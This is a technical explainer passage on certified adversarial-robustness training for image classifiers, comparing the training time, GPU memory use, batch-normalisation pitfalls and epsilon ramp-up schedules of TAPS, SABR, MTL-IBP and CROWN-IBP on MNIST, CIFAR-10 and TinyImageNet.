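TAPS splits the network in two, as Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting Certified and Adversarial Training*, explain:

1. Interval bounds for the first part give a range for every neuron at the split.
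2. For each wrong class, a separate attack searches these ranges for the values that make the class's margin smallest. The attacks run only through the second part.
3. The program puts the margins it has found into the loss.
4. It also continues the interval pass to the outputs and multiplies the two losses.

The attacks have no well-defined derivative with respect to the ranges they search, so TAPS assigns gradients with a fixed rule called the gradient connector. The closer an attacked value is to one end of its range, the more of its gradient goes to that end. A value in the middle sends no gradient to either end. The rule takes a few operations per neuron and allows both parts of the network to train together. COLT, a 2020 method with a similar split but no such rule, has to train in stages and takes almost two days for a four-layer network.

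STAPS combines TAPS with SABR. It first attacks the whole network to choose a small box, then runs TAPS on that box, so it needs two rounds of attacks.

The small worked network shows how the losses differ. Suppose again that its output is the only margin in a two-class problem and that every attack finds the worst point. The lowest true output is −33, at the input (2, 1.5). With λ = 0.1, SABR moves this point to (1.8, 1.5) and bounds a box of radius 0.2 around it. If TAPS and STAPS split the network after the first ReLU layer, TAPS attacks within the ranges [0, 7] and [0, 18], and STAPS attacks within [4.5, 5.7] and [0, 2].

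| Loss | Value |
|---|---|
| True robust loss | 33.0 |
| STAPS | 34.2 |
| SABR | 36.6 |
| TAPS, before multiplying by the interval loss | 42.0 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 | 44.5 |
| Intervals | 56.0 |

All four combined losses are closer to the true value than the interval loss. In a real network, attacks can miss the worst point, so the combined losses can fall below the true value.

### Estimates per batch

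In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues estimate how long each method takes per batch. As before, T is the time of an ordinary step, M is the number of attack steps across all restarts, and K is the number of classes. The time t is the portion of T spent in the first part of the network.

| Method | Time per batch |
|---|---|
| Intervals | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T |
| SABR | (M + 2)T |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
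| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T |

Two of these figures seem slightly low. MTL-IBP also needs an ordinary step on the attacked image, which brings its total to (M + 3)T, and TAPS needs another 2(T − t) to finish the interval pass. Neither correction matters much when the attack is long.

### How the number of classes returns

One interval pass covers every class, but TAPS attacks each class separately because an attack yields a single point, and the point that most reduces one margin usually differs from the point that most reduces another. If these attacks ran through the whole network, a TinyImageNet step with M = 3 would take about 200 × 4T = 800T.

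Attacks take less time when the second part of the network is small. By default, this part contains one ReLU layer. If it consists of CNN7's two fully connected layers, it accounts for 11% of the network's multiplications on CIFAR-10 and 3.8% on TinyImageNet. Ten attacks on this part take about as long as 1.1 attacks on the whole CIFAR-10 network, and 200 take about as long as 7.7 on the whole TinyImageNet network. The estimate for the TinyImageNet step falls from 800T to 33T.

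Moving the split one layer earlier adds the last convolution to the second part and roughly triples the number of multiplications in that part. On TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues found that the total training time of TAPS also roughly tripled, from 306,036 to 944,520 seconds on a TITAN RTX, while certified accuracy rose only from 20.82% to 20.84%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, increasing the second part from one ReLU layer to five raised certified accuracy from 57.48% to 61.56%. The network with five ReLU layers in the second part took 141,281 seconds to train on an RTX 3090. A network for ε = 8/255, with one ReLU layer in the second part and the same number of epochs, took 27,017 seconds.

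A single attack on the loss would remove the factor K, much as loss fusion does for linear bounds. Mao and colleagues tried this on MNIST at ε = 0.3. With three ReLU layers in the second part, certified accuracy was 92.91%, compared with 93.03% for separate attacks. With one ReLU layer, where the attacks take the least time, training collapsed, and the network classified only 31.47% of unaltered images correctly.

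### Measured training times

For CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues trained the networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 on a single RTX 2080 Ti. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet they used a single NVIDIA L4, a more recent data-centre card, so times are comparable within a benchmark but not always between benchmarks. The table gives the training times for SABR and MTL-IBP as multiples of the time for training with intervals alone.

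| Benchmark | GPU | SABR, estimated | SABR, measured | MTL-IBP, estimated | MTL-IBP, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | RTX 2080 Ti | 16 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | RTX 2080 Ti | 8.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | L4 | 13 | 2.0 | 13 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | RTX 2080 Ti | 16 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | L4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.2 |

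The estimates are fairly good for short attacks and much too high for long ones. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, SABR's attack takes 10 steps from each of 3 starting points, so M is 30 and a training step should take 32T, 16 times as long as with intervals. Training actually took 41,000 seconds, 3.7 times as long as the 11,000 seconds with intervals.

Mao and colleagues don't explain the difference. Attack steps skip the weight gradients, so they take two matrix products per layer instead of three. Accounting for this would lower the estimate only from 16 to 11, which is still three times the measured ratio. If an interval step takes 2T, each attack step in this run took about 0.18T. The same calculation gives 0.08T for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 0.5T for MNIST at ε = 0.1, so no single correction would fix the formula.

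The implementation may matter as much as the number of attack steps. On the same type of card, Müller and colleagues trained SABR for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with an eight-step attack. Their 180 epochs took 7 hours and 20 minutes, or 147 seconds per epoch. The CTBENCH run, with 30 attack steps, took 171 seconds per epoch, which is only 16% longer; by the formula, it should have taken more than three times as long. Even within CTBENCH, training on PGD attacks alone took 64,000 seconds in this setting, longer than SABR, which adds interval bounds to an attack.

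For TAPS, the formula also ignores the training schedule. The original procedure uses only the interval loss and a regulariser while ε grows, and starts the attacks once ε reaches its target. In the CTBENCH schedule for CIFAR-10, ε reaches its target about halfway through training. If CTBENCH follows the same procedure, TAPS should take about 10 times as long as interval training at ε = 8/255 and 62 times as long at 2/255, where the second part of the network has five ReLU layers. The measured factors were 3.0 and 9.2.

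In hyperparameter searches by Kaulen and colleagues, SABR and MTL-IBP took 1.9 to 2.5 times as long as interval bounds alone. The attacks used one to ten steps from a single starting point, and the times include a quick verification of each network. A factor of two to three is therefore a more realistic expectation for these two losses than the formula's result for a long attack.

### How strong the attack needs to be

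Shortening the attack is the simplest way to save time, and for some of these losses it has little effect on accuracy. Mao and colleagues found that MTL-IBP works best with one attack step in every setting except CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and that more steps lower certified accuracy. They suggest that certified training makes the loss smoother near each image, so a weak attack comes close to the worst point. They estimated smoothness by counting the neurons that switch between active and inactive within the box. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, interval training left about a third as many such neurons as a strong form of adversarial training.

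TAPS also works with weak attacks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, a one-step attack from one starting point gave a certified accuracy of 93.36%. Taking 100 steps from each of three starting points, or 300 times as many steps, raised it only to 93.55%.

SABR depends more on the attack, which determines where the small box goes. On the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, Müller and colleagues measured a certified accuracy of 61.0% with the eight-step attack and 58.2% with a single step. Certified accuracy fell to 27.4% when they left out the attack and centred the small box on the original image. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the number of attack steps was one of SABR's more influential settings.

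### Time and certified accuracy

The next table shows training time in thousands of seconds, followed by certified accuracy, for the CTBENCH networks.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2.1; 98.26% | 2.6; 93.80% | 12; 55.99% | 11; 35.28% | 67; 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP, fused | 5.6; 98.21% | 5.4; 93.90% | 27; 57.11% | 21; 32.59% | 200; 22.14% |
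| SABR | 18; 98.40% | 9.7; 93.68% | 24; 63.61% | 41; 35.34% | 110; 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 6.8; 98.37% | 5.5; 93.90% | 36; 64.41% | 22; 35.41% | 150; 27.73% |
| TAPS | 38; 98.52% | 7.1; 93.95% | 110; 61.27% | 33; 35.25% | 280; 21.58% |
| STAPS | 25; 98.47% | 14; 93.64% | 45; 64.21% | 99; 35.11% | 330; 22.31% |

The extra training time is most worthwhile when ε is small. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR takes twice as long as training with interval bounds alone and raises certified accuracy by 7.6 percentage points, although the network also takes somewhat longer to verify. MTL-IBP takes three times as long and raises it by 8.4 points. TAPS takes nine times as long and raises it by less than either.

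On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP gained the most for its training time. It took 150,000 seconds, compared with 67,000 for interval bounds alone, and gained 7.9 points over them. Fused CROWN-IBP took 200,000 seconds and STAPS took 330,000, but each gained less than three points. MTL-IBP avoids the separate attacks for 200 classes, and its attack has only one step.

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the attacks add almost nothing to certified accuracy. MTL-IBP takes twice as long to train as intervals alone and gains 0.13 points, while STAPS takes nine times as long and does slightly worse. These differences are too small to rank the methods, because the standard deviation for each method was between 0.18 and 0.62 points when Mao and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. But the attacks improve accuracy on unaltered images, from 48.51% with intervals to 52.71% with SABR and 54.28% with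 MTL-IBP.

### The ranking after fuller tuning

Each method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a table with one network per method can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared Pareto fronts. A network is on the front if no other network found in the search is at least as good on both accuracies and better on at least one. They tuned intervals, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP but not TAPS or STAPS. For each method, the table shows the network with the highest certified accuracy among those they list, with ordinary accuracy first.

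| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 69.18%; 55.99% | 50.98%; 35.35% | 32.12%; 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33%; 60.94% | 52.47%; 34.41% | 30.82%; 22.20% |
| SABR | 80.15%; 64.44% | 54.93%; 34.96% | 40.61%; 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87%; 64.54% | 54.18%; 35.27% | 39.75%; 30.67% |

At the smaller radii, the fuller search gives stronger evidence for including attacks in the loss. Only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined front for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and for TinyImageNet. SABR generally has higher ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP has higher certified accuracy. The largest change from CTBENCH is SABR's result on TinyImageNet, which rose from 20.96% to 28.86%. SABR was behind CROWN-IBP on that dataset in CTBENCH and is now well ahead.

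At ε = 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, and the differences between them are modest. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that interval training and CROWN-IBP give the best certified accuracy when a user wants high ordinary accuracy. The individual networks they list don't clearly support this. One interval network reaches 52.59% ordinary and 35.09% certified accuracy, and the MTL-IBP network in the table beats it on both. However, another interval network has the highest certified accuracy listed for this radius, 35.35%. Interval training also has the highest certified accuracy listed for MNIST at ε = 0.3, with 94.00% compared to 93.73% for MTL-IBP.

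Someone who mainly wants certified accuracy at a large radius therefore has little reason to spend compute on attacks. CROWN-IBP with separate margins saves no time compared with SABR and MTL-IBP, since its search on CIFAR-10 took longer.

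## GPU memory limits

A training step fails with an error if it needs more memory than the GPU has, whereas a slow step still finishes. GPU memory therefore limits which bounds a user can train with and how large the batches can be. Memory is rarely a problem for interval bounds, but it is for linear bounds, because their memory use grows with the number of neurons times the number of outputs.

### What a training step keeps in memory

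Part of the memory use doesn't depend on the batch size. CNN7's weights, gradients and optimiser averages take 275 MB, and interval bounds add 69 MB for the absolute values of the weights. The GPU's own software and the working space for convolutions also take up memory.

The rest of the memory use grows with the number of images in the batch, because training must store the inputs to each weight to compute its gradient. Ordinary training stores several sets of CNN7's hidden values for each CIFAR-10 image, and each set takes 0.92 MB.

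Interval bounds need at least twice as much activation memory as an ordinary forward pass, since every neuron has a lower and an upper value. Most programs need more because they also store centres and radii for the affine layers, and often the values from the ordinary pass that supplies the normalisation statistics.

Attacks add little to peak memory because their steps run one after another, and the program can discard a step's values once it has the gradient for the input. SABR therefore needs about the same peak memory with 30 attack steps as with one. TAPS needs more because it has a separate attack point for each class. If the second part of the network consists of CNN7's fully connected layers, each point has 32,768 values. For a batch of 128 images, the points take 0.17 GB with ten classes and 3.4 GB with 200.

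### The coefficient matrices of linear bounds

At each layer, CROWN-IBP's coefficients form a matrix for every image, with a row per margin and a column per neuron. In 32-bit numbers, the memory for one layer is

$$4 \text{ bytes} \times K \times \text{neurons in the layer} \times \text{images in the batch}$$

Only K − 1 rows are strictly necessary, but the difference is small. CNN7's first convolution has 65,536 neurons on CIFAR-10, so with ten classes and a batch of 256, the matrices hold 168 million coefficients and take 0.67 GB. The table repeats the calculation for larger datasets. The interval column counts only the lower and upper values, and the fused column has a single row per image.

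| Dataset | Classes | First-layer neurons | Batch | Intervals | Fused | Separate margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 65,536 | 256 | 0.13 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.67 GB |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 262,144 | 100 | 0.21 GB | 0.10 GB | 21 GB |
| ImageNet at 64×64 | 1,000 | 262,144 | 100 | 0.21 GB | 0.10 GB | 105 GB |

These figures cover one layer. When a program only evaluates a bound, it can delete a layer's matrix as soon as it has computed the next one, as the algorithm of Xu and colleagues does. In training, the matrices have to stay in memory because the step that removes an affine layer turns the row a into aW, and the gradient for W depends on a.

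In the small worked network, computing the lower bound produces five rows of two coefficients each. A verifier can overwrite each row with the next, so it never holds more than four coefficients at once, while training has to keep nearly all ten. With ten classes instead of one output, training would have to keep up to 90.

Storing one coefficient per row and neuron for all hidden layers of CNN7 takes 2.4 GB on CIFAR-10 at the batch size in the table, and 66 GB on TinyImageNet. The actual requirement is several times higher because the ReLU step handles positive and negative coefficients separately, which creates more copies.

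### Full CROWN

Full CROWN also needs a matrix row for every hidden neuron. The matrix between CNN7's first two convolutions takes 17 GB per image, or 34 GB if the program computes lower and upper bounds at the same time.

Lyu and colleagues ran into this limit with a much smaller network. CROWN needed more than 12 GB to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network, even though verification doesn't have to store anything for gradients. They explain that CROWN records a matrix between any two layers, so its memory use grows with the product of the two layers' widths.

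Gowal and colleagues' largest model didn't fit on their 12 GB GPU with CROWN either. Verifying one image on a CPU, using main memory, took about half an hour. At that speed, computing the bounds for one training batch of 128 images would take more than two and a half days.

### Measured memory

Xu and colleagues recorded GPU memory use and time per epoch in the same runs, with batch sizes of 256 on CIFAR-10 and 100 on TinyImageNet.

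| Dataset | Network | Ordinary (GB) | Intervals (GB) | Fused CROWN-IBP (GB) | Separate margins (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN7 | 4.42 | 7.06 | 10.34 | 20.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | DenseNet | 6.58 | 16.78 | 27.50 | out of memory |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | 7.18 | 13.50 | 21.98 | out of memory |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNeXt | 4.74 | 11.34 | 18.58 | 43.68 |
| TinyImageNet | CNN7 | 4.22 | 7.12 | 10.57 | out of memory |
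| TinyImageNet | DenseNet | 8.55 | 20.55 | 34.81 | out of memory |
| TinyImageNet | WideResNet | 10.91 | 24.05 | 39.08 | out of memory |
| TinyImageNet | ResNeXt | 4.31 | 7.05 | 11.66 | out of memory |

The figures must be totals over all four graphics cards, because several are far above the 11 GB that each GTX 1080 Ti has. ResNeXt with separate margins used nearly all of the cards' combined 44 GB.

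Interval training took 1.6 to 2.6 times as much memory as ordinary training, and fused CROWN-IBP took 2.3 to 4.2 times as much. These ratios understate what the bounds add, because they include memory that doesn't depend on the batch. Xu and colleagues also report the largest batch that fitted on the four cards. Assuming that this batch filled all 44 GB, the two measurements together separate the memory per image from the fixed part. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10, this gives the following estimates:

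| Training method | Largest batch | Memory per image | Fixed memory, four cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 4.3 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Intervals | 3,000 | 13 MB | 3.6 GB |
| Fused CROWN-IBP | 1,700 | 23 MB | 4.4 GB |
| CROWN-IBP, separate margins | 600 | 68 MB | 3.0 GB |

Every method uses a fixed amount of memory, about 1 GB per card. Per image, training with intervals takes about three times as much memory as ordinary training, and training with separate margins takes 16 times as much. Going from one row to nine adds 45 MB, or 5.6 MB per row. The coefficients in a row, one per neuron, take 0.92 MB, so the program apparently keeps about six copies of each row.

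The maximum batch sizes for the other networks follow almost the same pattern. On both datasets, ordinary training could process 3.0 to 3.6 times as many images at once as interval training, and 5.5 to 6.7 times as many as fused CROWN-IBP. Compared with CROWN-IBP with separate margins, the factor was 15 to 19 on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, it was 300 for CNN7 and 267 for ResNeXt, while DenseNet and WideResNet didn't fit in memory with separate margins, even with one image per card.

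auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper*, a guide to repeating these experiments, translates the limits into hardware. On two GTX 1080 Ti cards, CIFAR-10 training can use a batch of 256 with loss fusion but only 64 or fewer without it. The lower limit fits the larger networks. DenseNet could take 150 images on four cards with separate margins, which would be about 75 on two, while CNN7 could take several times as many. For TinyImageNet, the guide specifies four cards, loss fusion and a batch of 100 to 256, depending on the network. MNIST experiments fit on a single card.

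### Smaller batches and gradient accumulation

The simplest way to save memory is to use a smaller batch. Xu and colleagues normally trained on TinyImageNet with 120 images at a time but reduced this to 110 for WideResNet because of memory, even with loss fusion. That reduction hardly matters, but CNN7 with separate margins allows only 12 images per batch. An epoch then has more than 8,000 steps, each based on a noisier gradient, and the GPU does less work at once.

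Small batches also make batch normalisation less reliable. In the common setup where each card normalises its own images, a batch of 12 split across four cards leaves three images per card. The mean and variance are still computed from thousands of positions in a convolutional layer, but from only three values per neuron in CNN7's fully connected hidden layer.

Shi and colleagues used gradient accumulation on their single GPU. This method splits a batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the weights. Splitting a batch of 128 images into four pieces reduces memory use to that of a batch of 32. Without batch normalisation, the result is the same as for the whole batch, apart from rounding.

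Batch normalisation normally computes a separate mean and standard deviation for each piece of a split batch. Suppose a neuron has the values 1, 3, 5 and 7 for a batch of four images. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so normalisation turns the 3 into −0.45 and the 5 into 0.45. If the program processes the images in two pairs, the means are 2 and 6 and the standard deviation is 1 in each. The 3 becomes 1 and the 5 becomes −1, so the ReLU keeps the 3 and zeroes the 5, the reverse of what it does with the full batch. Normalisation also divides the radius of interval bounds by the standard deviation, so every interval for this neuron is 2.24 times as wide as it would be without the split.

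Mao and colleagues found this error in existing implementations of certified training. They say it makes gradient accumulation ineffective because the quality of the statistics depends strongly on the batch size. Their library computes the statistics from the full batch and uses them for every piece. This takes an additional forward pass, which they consider a small overhead in certified training.

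The operation count supports them. A forward pass takes about a third of an ordinary step, T, so it would add 17% to an interval step of 2T, 8% to a fused CROWN-IBP step of 4T, and 1% to an estimated 32T for SABR with 30 attack steps. The pass needs little memory because it stores nothing for gradients. With a batch of 128, the input and output of CNN7's second convolution together take 67 MB.

It isn't clear how much the faulty statistics reduce accuracy. Mao and colleagues changed other parts of the implementation and the settings at the same time, and they say the effects can't be fully separated.

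### More cards

Several GPUs can share a batch. Each GPU holds a full copy of the weights and processes some of the images, and the GPUs then combine their gradients. Xu and colleagues used their four GPUs this way. For CNN7, duplicating the weights adds little to the total memory, because the values and coefficients of the images take up far more.

This method divides the batch among cards but keeps each image on one card. If the matrices for a single image exceed the memory of one card, adding cards doesn't help, which is why DenseNet and WideResNet failed on TinyImageNet. Zhang and colleagues used 32 TPU cores with up to 512 GB in total, or up to 16 GB per core. A program could also divide the margins of one image among several cards, since each row passes through the network independently. The cards would then have to exchange the margin bounds before computing the loss.

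### Recomputing instead of storing

A program can also save memory by discarding values in the forward pass and recomputing them when they are needed for the gradient. The simplest version repeats the whole forward computation once. An interval step then takes eight matrix products per layer instead of six, a third more.

For separate margins, the program can go through the classes in groups:

1. It computes all margin bounds without keeping any coefficients.
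2. It computes the loss and its derivative with respect to each margin bound.
3. It repeats the backward bound pass for one group of margins at a time, this time keeping the coefficients, and adds the group's gradients to the total.

Processing margins in groups of ten would cut the memory for the coefficients on TinyImageNet to about a twentieth of the usual amount. But every row would need four products per layer instead of three, which raises the estimate for a training step from 201T to about 267T. Recomputation therefore lets separate margins fit on a GPU, but it lengthens a training step that is already too slow.

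### Compact storage for convolutions

Most coefficients in full CROWN's matrices are zero. A neuron in CNN7's second convolution depends on a 3×3 patch of the first, which has 64 channels, so at most 576 of its 65,536 coefficients are nonzero. Storing only the patches reduces the 17 GB matrix to about 0.15 GB per image.

The patches grow as the rows move back through more layers. A neuron in the fifth convolution depends on a 13×13 patch of the first, which contains 10,816 neurons. For all 32,768 neurons of the fifth convolution, the compact matrix takes 1.4 GB per image, compared with 8.6 GB for the full one. A batch of 128 images would still need about 180 GB for this one matrix. Full CROWN would take at least as long as before, and longer if the GPU handles patches less efficiently than ordinary matrices.

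Compact storage saves almost no memory in CROWN-IBP, because its rows start at the outputs and pass first through the fully connected layers, where every margin depends on all neurons of the last convolution.

### What newer cards change

Kaulen and colleagues ran each experiment on a single H100, which has 80 or 94 GB of memory depending on the version. They trained with batches of 512, four times the usual size for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. They used separate margins on CIFAR-10, where a batch of this size needs about 36 GB for CNN7 by the estimates above, so it fits easily on one H100. The same batch would have taken most of the memory on Xu and colleagues' four cards.

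Separate margins still take too much memory with 200 classes. The measurements on TinyImageNet imply roughly 3 GB per image for CNN7. Xu and colleagues had cropped the images to 56×56 pixels, so a full 64×64 image would need about 4 GB. A 94 GB card could hold just over 20 full images, and NVIDIA's B300, a 2025 data-centre card with 288 GB, could hold about 70. The usual batch of 128 would take around 500 GB, and a batch of 512 around 2,000 GB. With 1,000 classes, each image would take about 20 GB.

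Loss fusion avoids this problem on much cheaper hardware. For a batch of 128 full-size TinyImageNet images, fused CROWN-IBP needs about 12 GB by the same method. That is slightly too much for an 11 GB RTX 2080 Ti, but it fits on the 24 GB L4 that Mao and colleagues used for this dataset. On CIFAR-10, the fused version needs about 4 GB, and interval training needs less than 3 GB.

With these methods, a GPU with more memory would mainly allow larger batches, which don't seem to improve the networks. In preliminary experiments, Kaulen and colleagues found that larger batches hurt the results of certified training. They still used a batch size of 512 to make full use of their GPUs, which matters when a search includes hundreds of training runs. They don't report how much accuracy this lost. The extra memory may be more useful for separate margins or wider networks, at least on datasets with few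 classes.

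## Training schedules and hyperparameter search

A step of interval training takes two to three times as long as an ordinary step, yet the first successful runs on CIFAR-10 lasted thousands of epochs. Training often fails if it uses the full ε from the start, so ε has to grow gradually. Researchers have since shortened the schedule about twentyfold, but they now repeat the whole run hundreds of times to find good hyperparameters.

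### Why ε has to grow slowly

An untrained network widens intervals enormously. Shi and colleagues measure this with the *difference gain*, the factor by which the average interval width grows from one layer to the next. Suppose each neuron in layer i has $n_i$ inputs, and the layer's random weights have an average absolute value of $E|W_i|$. The layer multiplies the average width by $n_i E|W_i|$. The ReLU before it halves the average width, because random weights are as likely to centre an interval below 0 as above it. With $\Delta_i$ for the width in layer i, the gain is

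$$\frac{E(\Delta_i)}{E(\Delta_{i-1})} = \frac{n_i}{2}\,E|W_i|$$

Under Xavier initialisation, a common way to draw the starting weights, the gain is $\sqrt{n_i}/4$. For CNN7 on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation, the gain is 1.3 for the first convolution, 6 for each of the next two, 8.5 for each of the last two and 45 for the large fully connected layer. Their product is about 150,000. At ε = 8/255, an input interval is 0.063 wide, so the average interval in the last hidden layer is more than 9,000 wide, and a loss computed from such wide intervals depends little on the images.

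Interval training also tends to switch neurons off. If a neuron's upper bound is at or below 0, its interval has zero width after the ReLU, so pushing neurons into this state is an easy way to tighten the bounds. But a neuron that is off passes no gradient back, so training rarely reactivates it, and it no longer helps to tell the classes apart.

In the extreme case, a whole layer dies and the network gives every image the same scores. If all ten scores are equal, the loss is log 10, or about 2.3. This is far below the loss bound for an untrained network at full ε, so gradient descent can settle there, with 10% accuracy. Zhang and colleagues found that training purely on interval bounds frequently diverges.

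When ε is close to 0, the bound almost equals the ordinary loss, and the network can learn to classify. Each small increase in ε then widens the intervals a little, and training has time to adjust the weights that widen them most. Shi and colleagues liken a long ramp-up to a very slow search for better starting weights.

### The phases of a run

Most certified training runs now have three phases:

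1. During warm-up, the network trains on the ordinary loss, usually for a single epoch.
2. During ramp-up, ε rises from 0 to its target. Methods that mix several losses or bounds usually shift their weights in this phase as well.
3. For the remaining epochs, the network trains at full ε. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, drops twice in this phase, typically to a fifth of its value each time.

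Early work raised ε linearly. Later work mostly uses a smoothed schedule, in which ε grows exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. The exponential phase keeps ε very small while the intervals are loosest.

The target ε for training can be higher than the ε used for testing. Zhang and colleagues trained at 1.1 times the test ε on CIFAR-10. On MNIST they trained at ε = 0.4 and tested the same networks at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so one training run covered all three values.

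### Three changes that shortened the ramp-up

Shi and colleagues made three changes that address the exploding intervals and dead neurons. The first is a new initialisation that draws the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{2\pi}/n_i$. The average absolute weight is then $2/n_i$, and the difference gain is exactly 1. In CNN7's large fully connected layer, the weights start about 45 times smaller than under Xavier initialisation.

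The second change is that CNN7 now has batch normalisation after every layer but the last. Earlier networks used it only in some layers, and often not in the fully connected ones. Normalisation moves the intervals towards 0, so fewer of them are entirely negative.

The third change adds two penalties to the loss during ramp-up. One applies when a layer's average interval becomes too wide relative to the input's:

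$$L_{\text{tightness}} = \frac{1}{\tau m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tau - \frac{\hat{E}(\Delta_0)}{\hat{E}(\Delta_i)}\right)$$

Here m is the number of hidden layers, $\hat{E}$ is the average over the current batch, and τ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, the penalty starts once a layer's intervals are on average more than twice as wide as the input's. The other penalty applies when active neurons, whose inputs are always positive, contribute much more or much less than dead ones to the mean or variance of the interval centres in a layer. Both penalties fade out as ε approaches its target.

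The table shows how much each change helped CNN7 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The figures are certified errors, averaged over five runs. The short schedule has a 20-epoch ramp-up and the long one an 80-epoch ramp-up.

| Batch normalisation | New initialisation | Penalties | 70 epochs | 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | no | 70.18% | 69.43% |
| Convolutions only | no | no | 71.12% | 69.21% |
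| All layers but the last | no | no | 69.88% | 67.01% |
| All layers but the last | yes | no | 69.60% | 67.63% |
| All layers but the last | no | yes | 69.29% | 66.34% |
| All layers but the last | yes | yes | 68.81% | 65.58% |

With the longer schedule, batch normalisation accounts for 2.4 of the 3.9 points gained. The new initialisation doesn't help on its own with this schedule, perhaps because the smaller weights also shrink the network's ordinary values, which matter most while ε is small. Combined with the penalties, the initialisation lowers the error by another 0.8 points.

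The penalties add little computation. On one RTX 2080 Ti, an epoch took 64.0 seconds with them and 54.8 seconds without. The full 160 epochs took 9,512 seconds with the penalties, compared with 8,748 for plain interval training and 10,641 for CROWN-IBP with loss fusion.

### From 3,200 epochs to 160

The next table compares schedules for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. GPU time is the run time multiplied by the number of GPUs. Shi and colleagues collected the older figures from earlier papers, whose networks differ slightly from theirs.

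| Work | Warm-up + ramp-up | Total epochs | GPU time | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, intervals | 5,000 + 50,000 steps | 3,200 | 45 hours | 68.44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP | 320 + 1,600 epochs | 3,200 | 101 hours | 66.94% |
| Xu and colleagues, fused CROWN-IBP | 100 + 800 epochs | 2,000 | 58 hours | 66.62% |
| Lyu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with a new activation function | 320 + 1,600 epochs | 3,200 | 153 hours | 65.08% |
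| Shi and colleagues, intervals | 1 + 80 epochs | 160 | 2.6 hours | 65.58% |

The other runs took 17 to 58 times as much GPU time as the run by Shi and colleagues, and only the one by Lyu and colleagues reached a lower error. Gowal and colleagues also relied on an added attack loss to reach their 68.44% error, and the 45 hours don't appear to include the time for it. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the error was 73.52% without this loss.

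Much of this saving was available without the new initialisation or the penalties. Plain interval training with full batch normalisation reached 67.01% in 160 epochs, about the same as CROWN-IBP after 3,200. The number of weight updates fell less than the number of epochs. An 80-epoch ramp-up with a batch size of 128 takes 31,280 steps, compared with the 50,000 that Gowal and colleagues used. But epochs are the better measure of computation, which grows with the number of images processed.

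The saving was similar on TinyImageNet. Xu and colleagues had trained for 800 epochs to reach a certified error of 84.14%, while Shi and colleagues reached 82.36% in 80 epochs.

### How error depends on schedule length

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ramp-up could be shortened without these changes. They trained eight medium-sized networks per dataset, with ramp-ups of 30, 60, 90 and 120 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 10, 15, 30 and 60 on MNIST, and compared the best, median and worst certified errors. CROWN-IBP did better than interval training at every length. With a short ramp-up and no ordinary loss mixed in, interval training failed to converge reliably on all the networks. CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds make each step slower but allow a shorter schedule.

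That advantage didn't appear in the networks of Shi and colleagues. In their 160-epoch runs, CROWN-IBP had a certified error of 69.67%, compared with 67.01% for plain interval training. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they used loss fusion, and full batch normalisation had already made interval training more stable.

Even with all three changes, a schedule can be too short. Cutting the run from 160 to 70 epochs would reduce training time from 9,512 to about 4,000 seconds but raise the certified error from 65.58% to 68.81%. On TinyImageNet, by contrast, shortening the ramp-up from 20 to 10 epochs in an 80-epoch run raised CNN7's error by only 0.09 points.

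### Current schedules and run times

Schedules have become somewhat longer again since 2021. Mao and colleagues train for 70 to 240 epochs in CTBENCH, depending on the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues train for 70 epochs on MNIST, 160 on TinyImageNet and on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, and 260 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They fix these totals in advance but include the ramp-up length in the search. The SABR networks they list have ramp-ups of 104 to 108 epochs for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and 25 to 44 epochs for TinyImageNet.

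*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports run times on a single GPU from roughly 5 hours on CIFAR-10 to 4 days on 64×64 ImageNet. The table shows the paper's measurements for CC-IBP on an RTX 8000. The last column is for an optional teacher, a network trained only on attacked images. The certified network learns to imitate the teacher's last hidden layer.

| Benchmark | Epochs | Ramp-up | Learning rate drops at | Training | Teacher |
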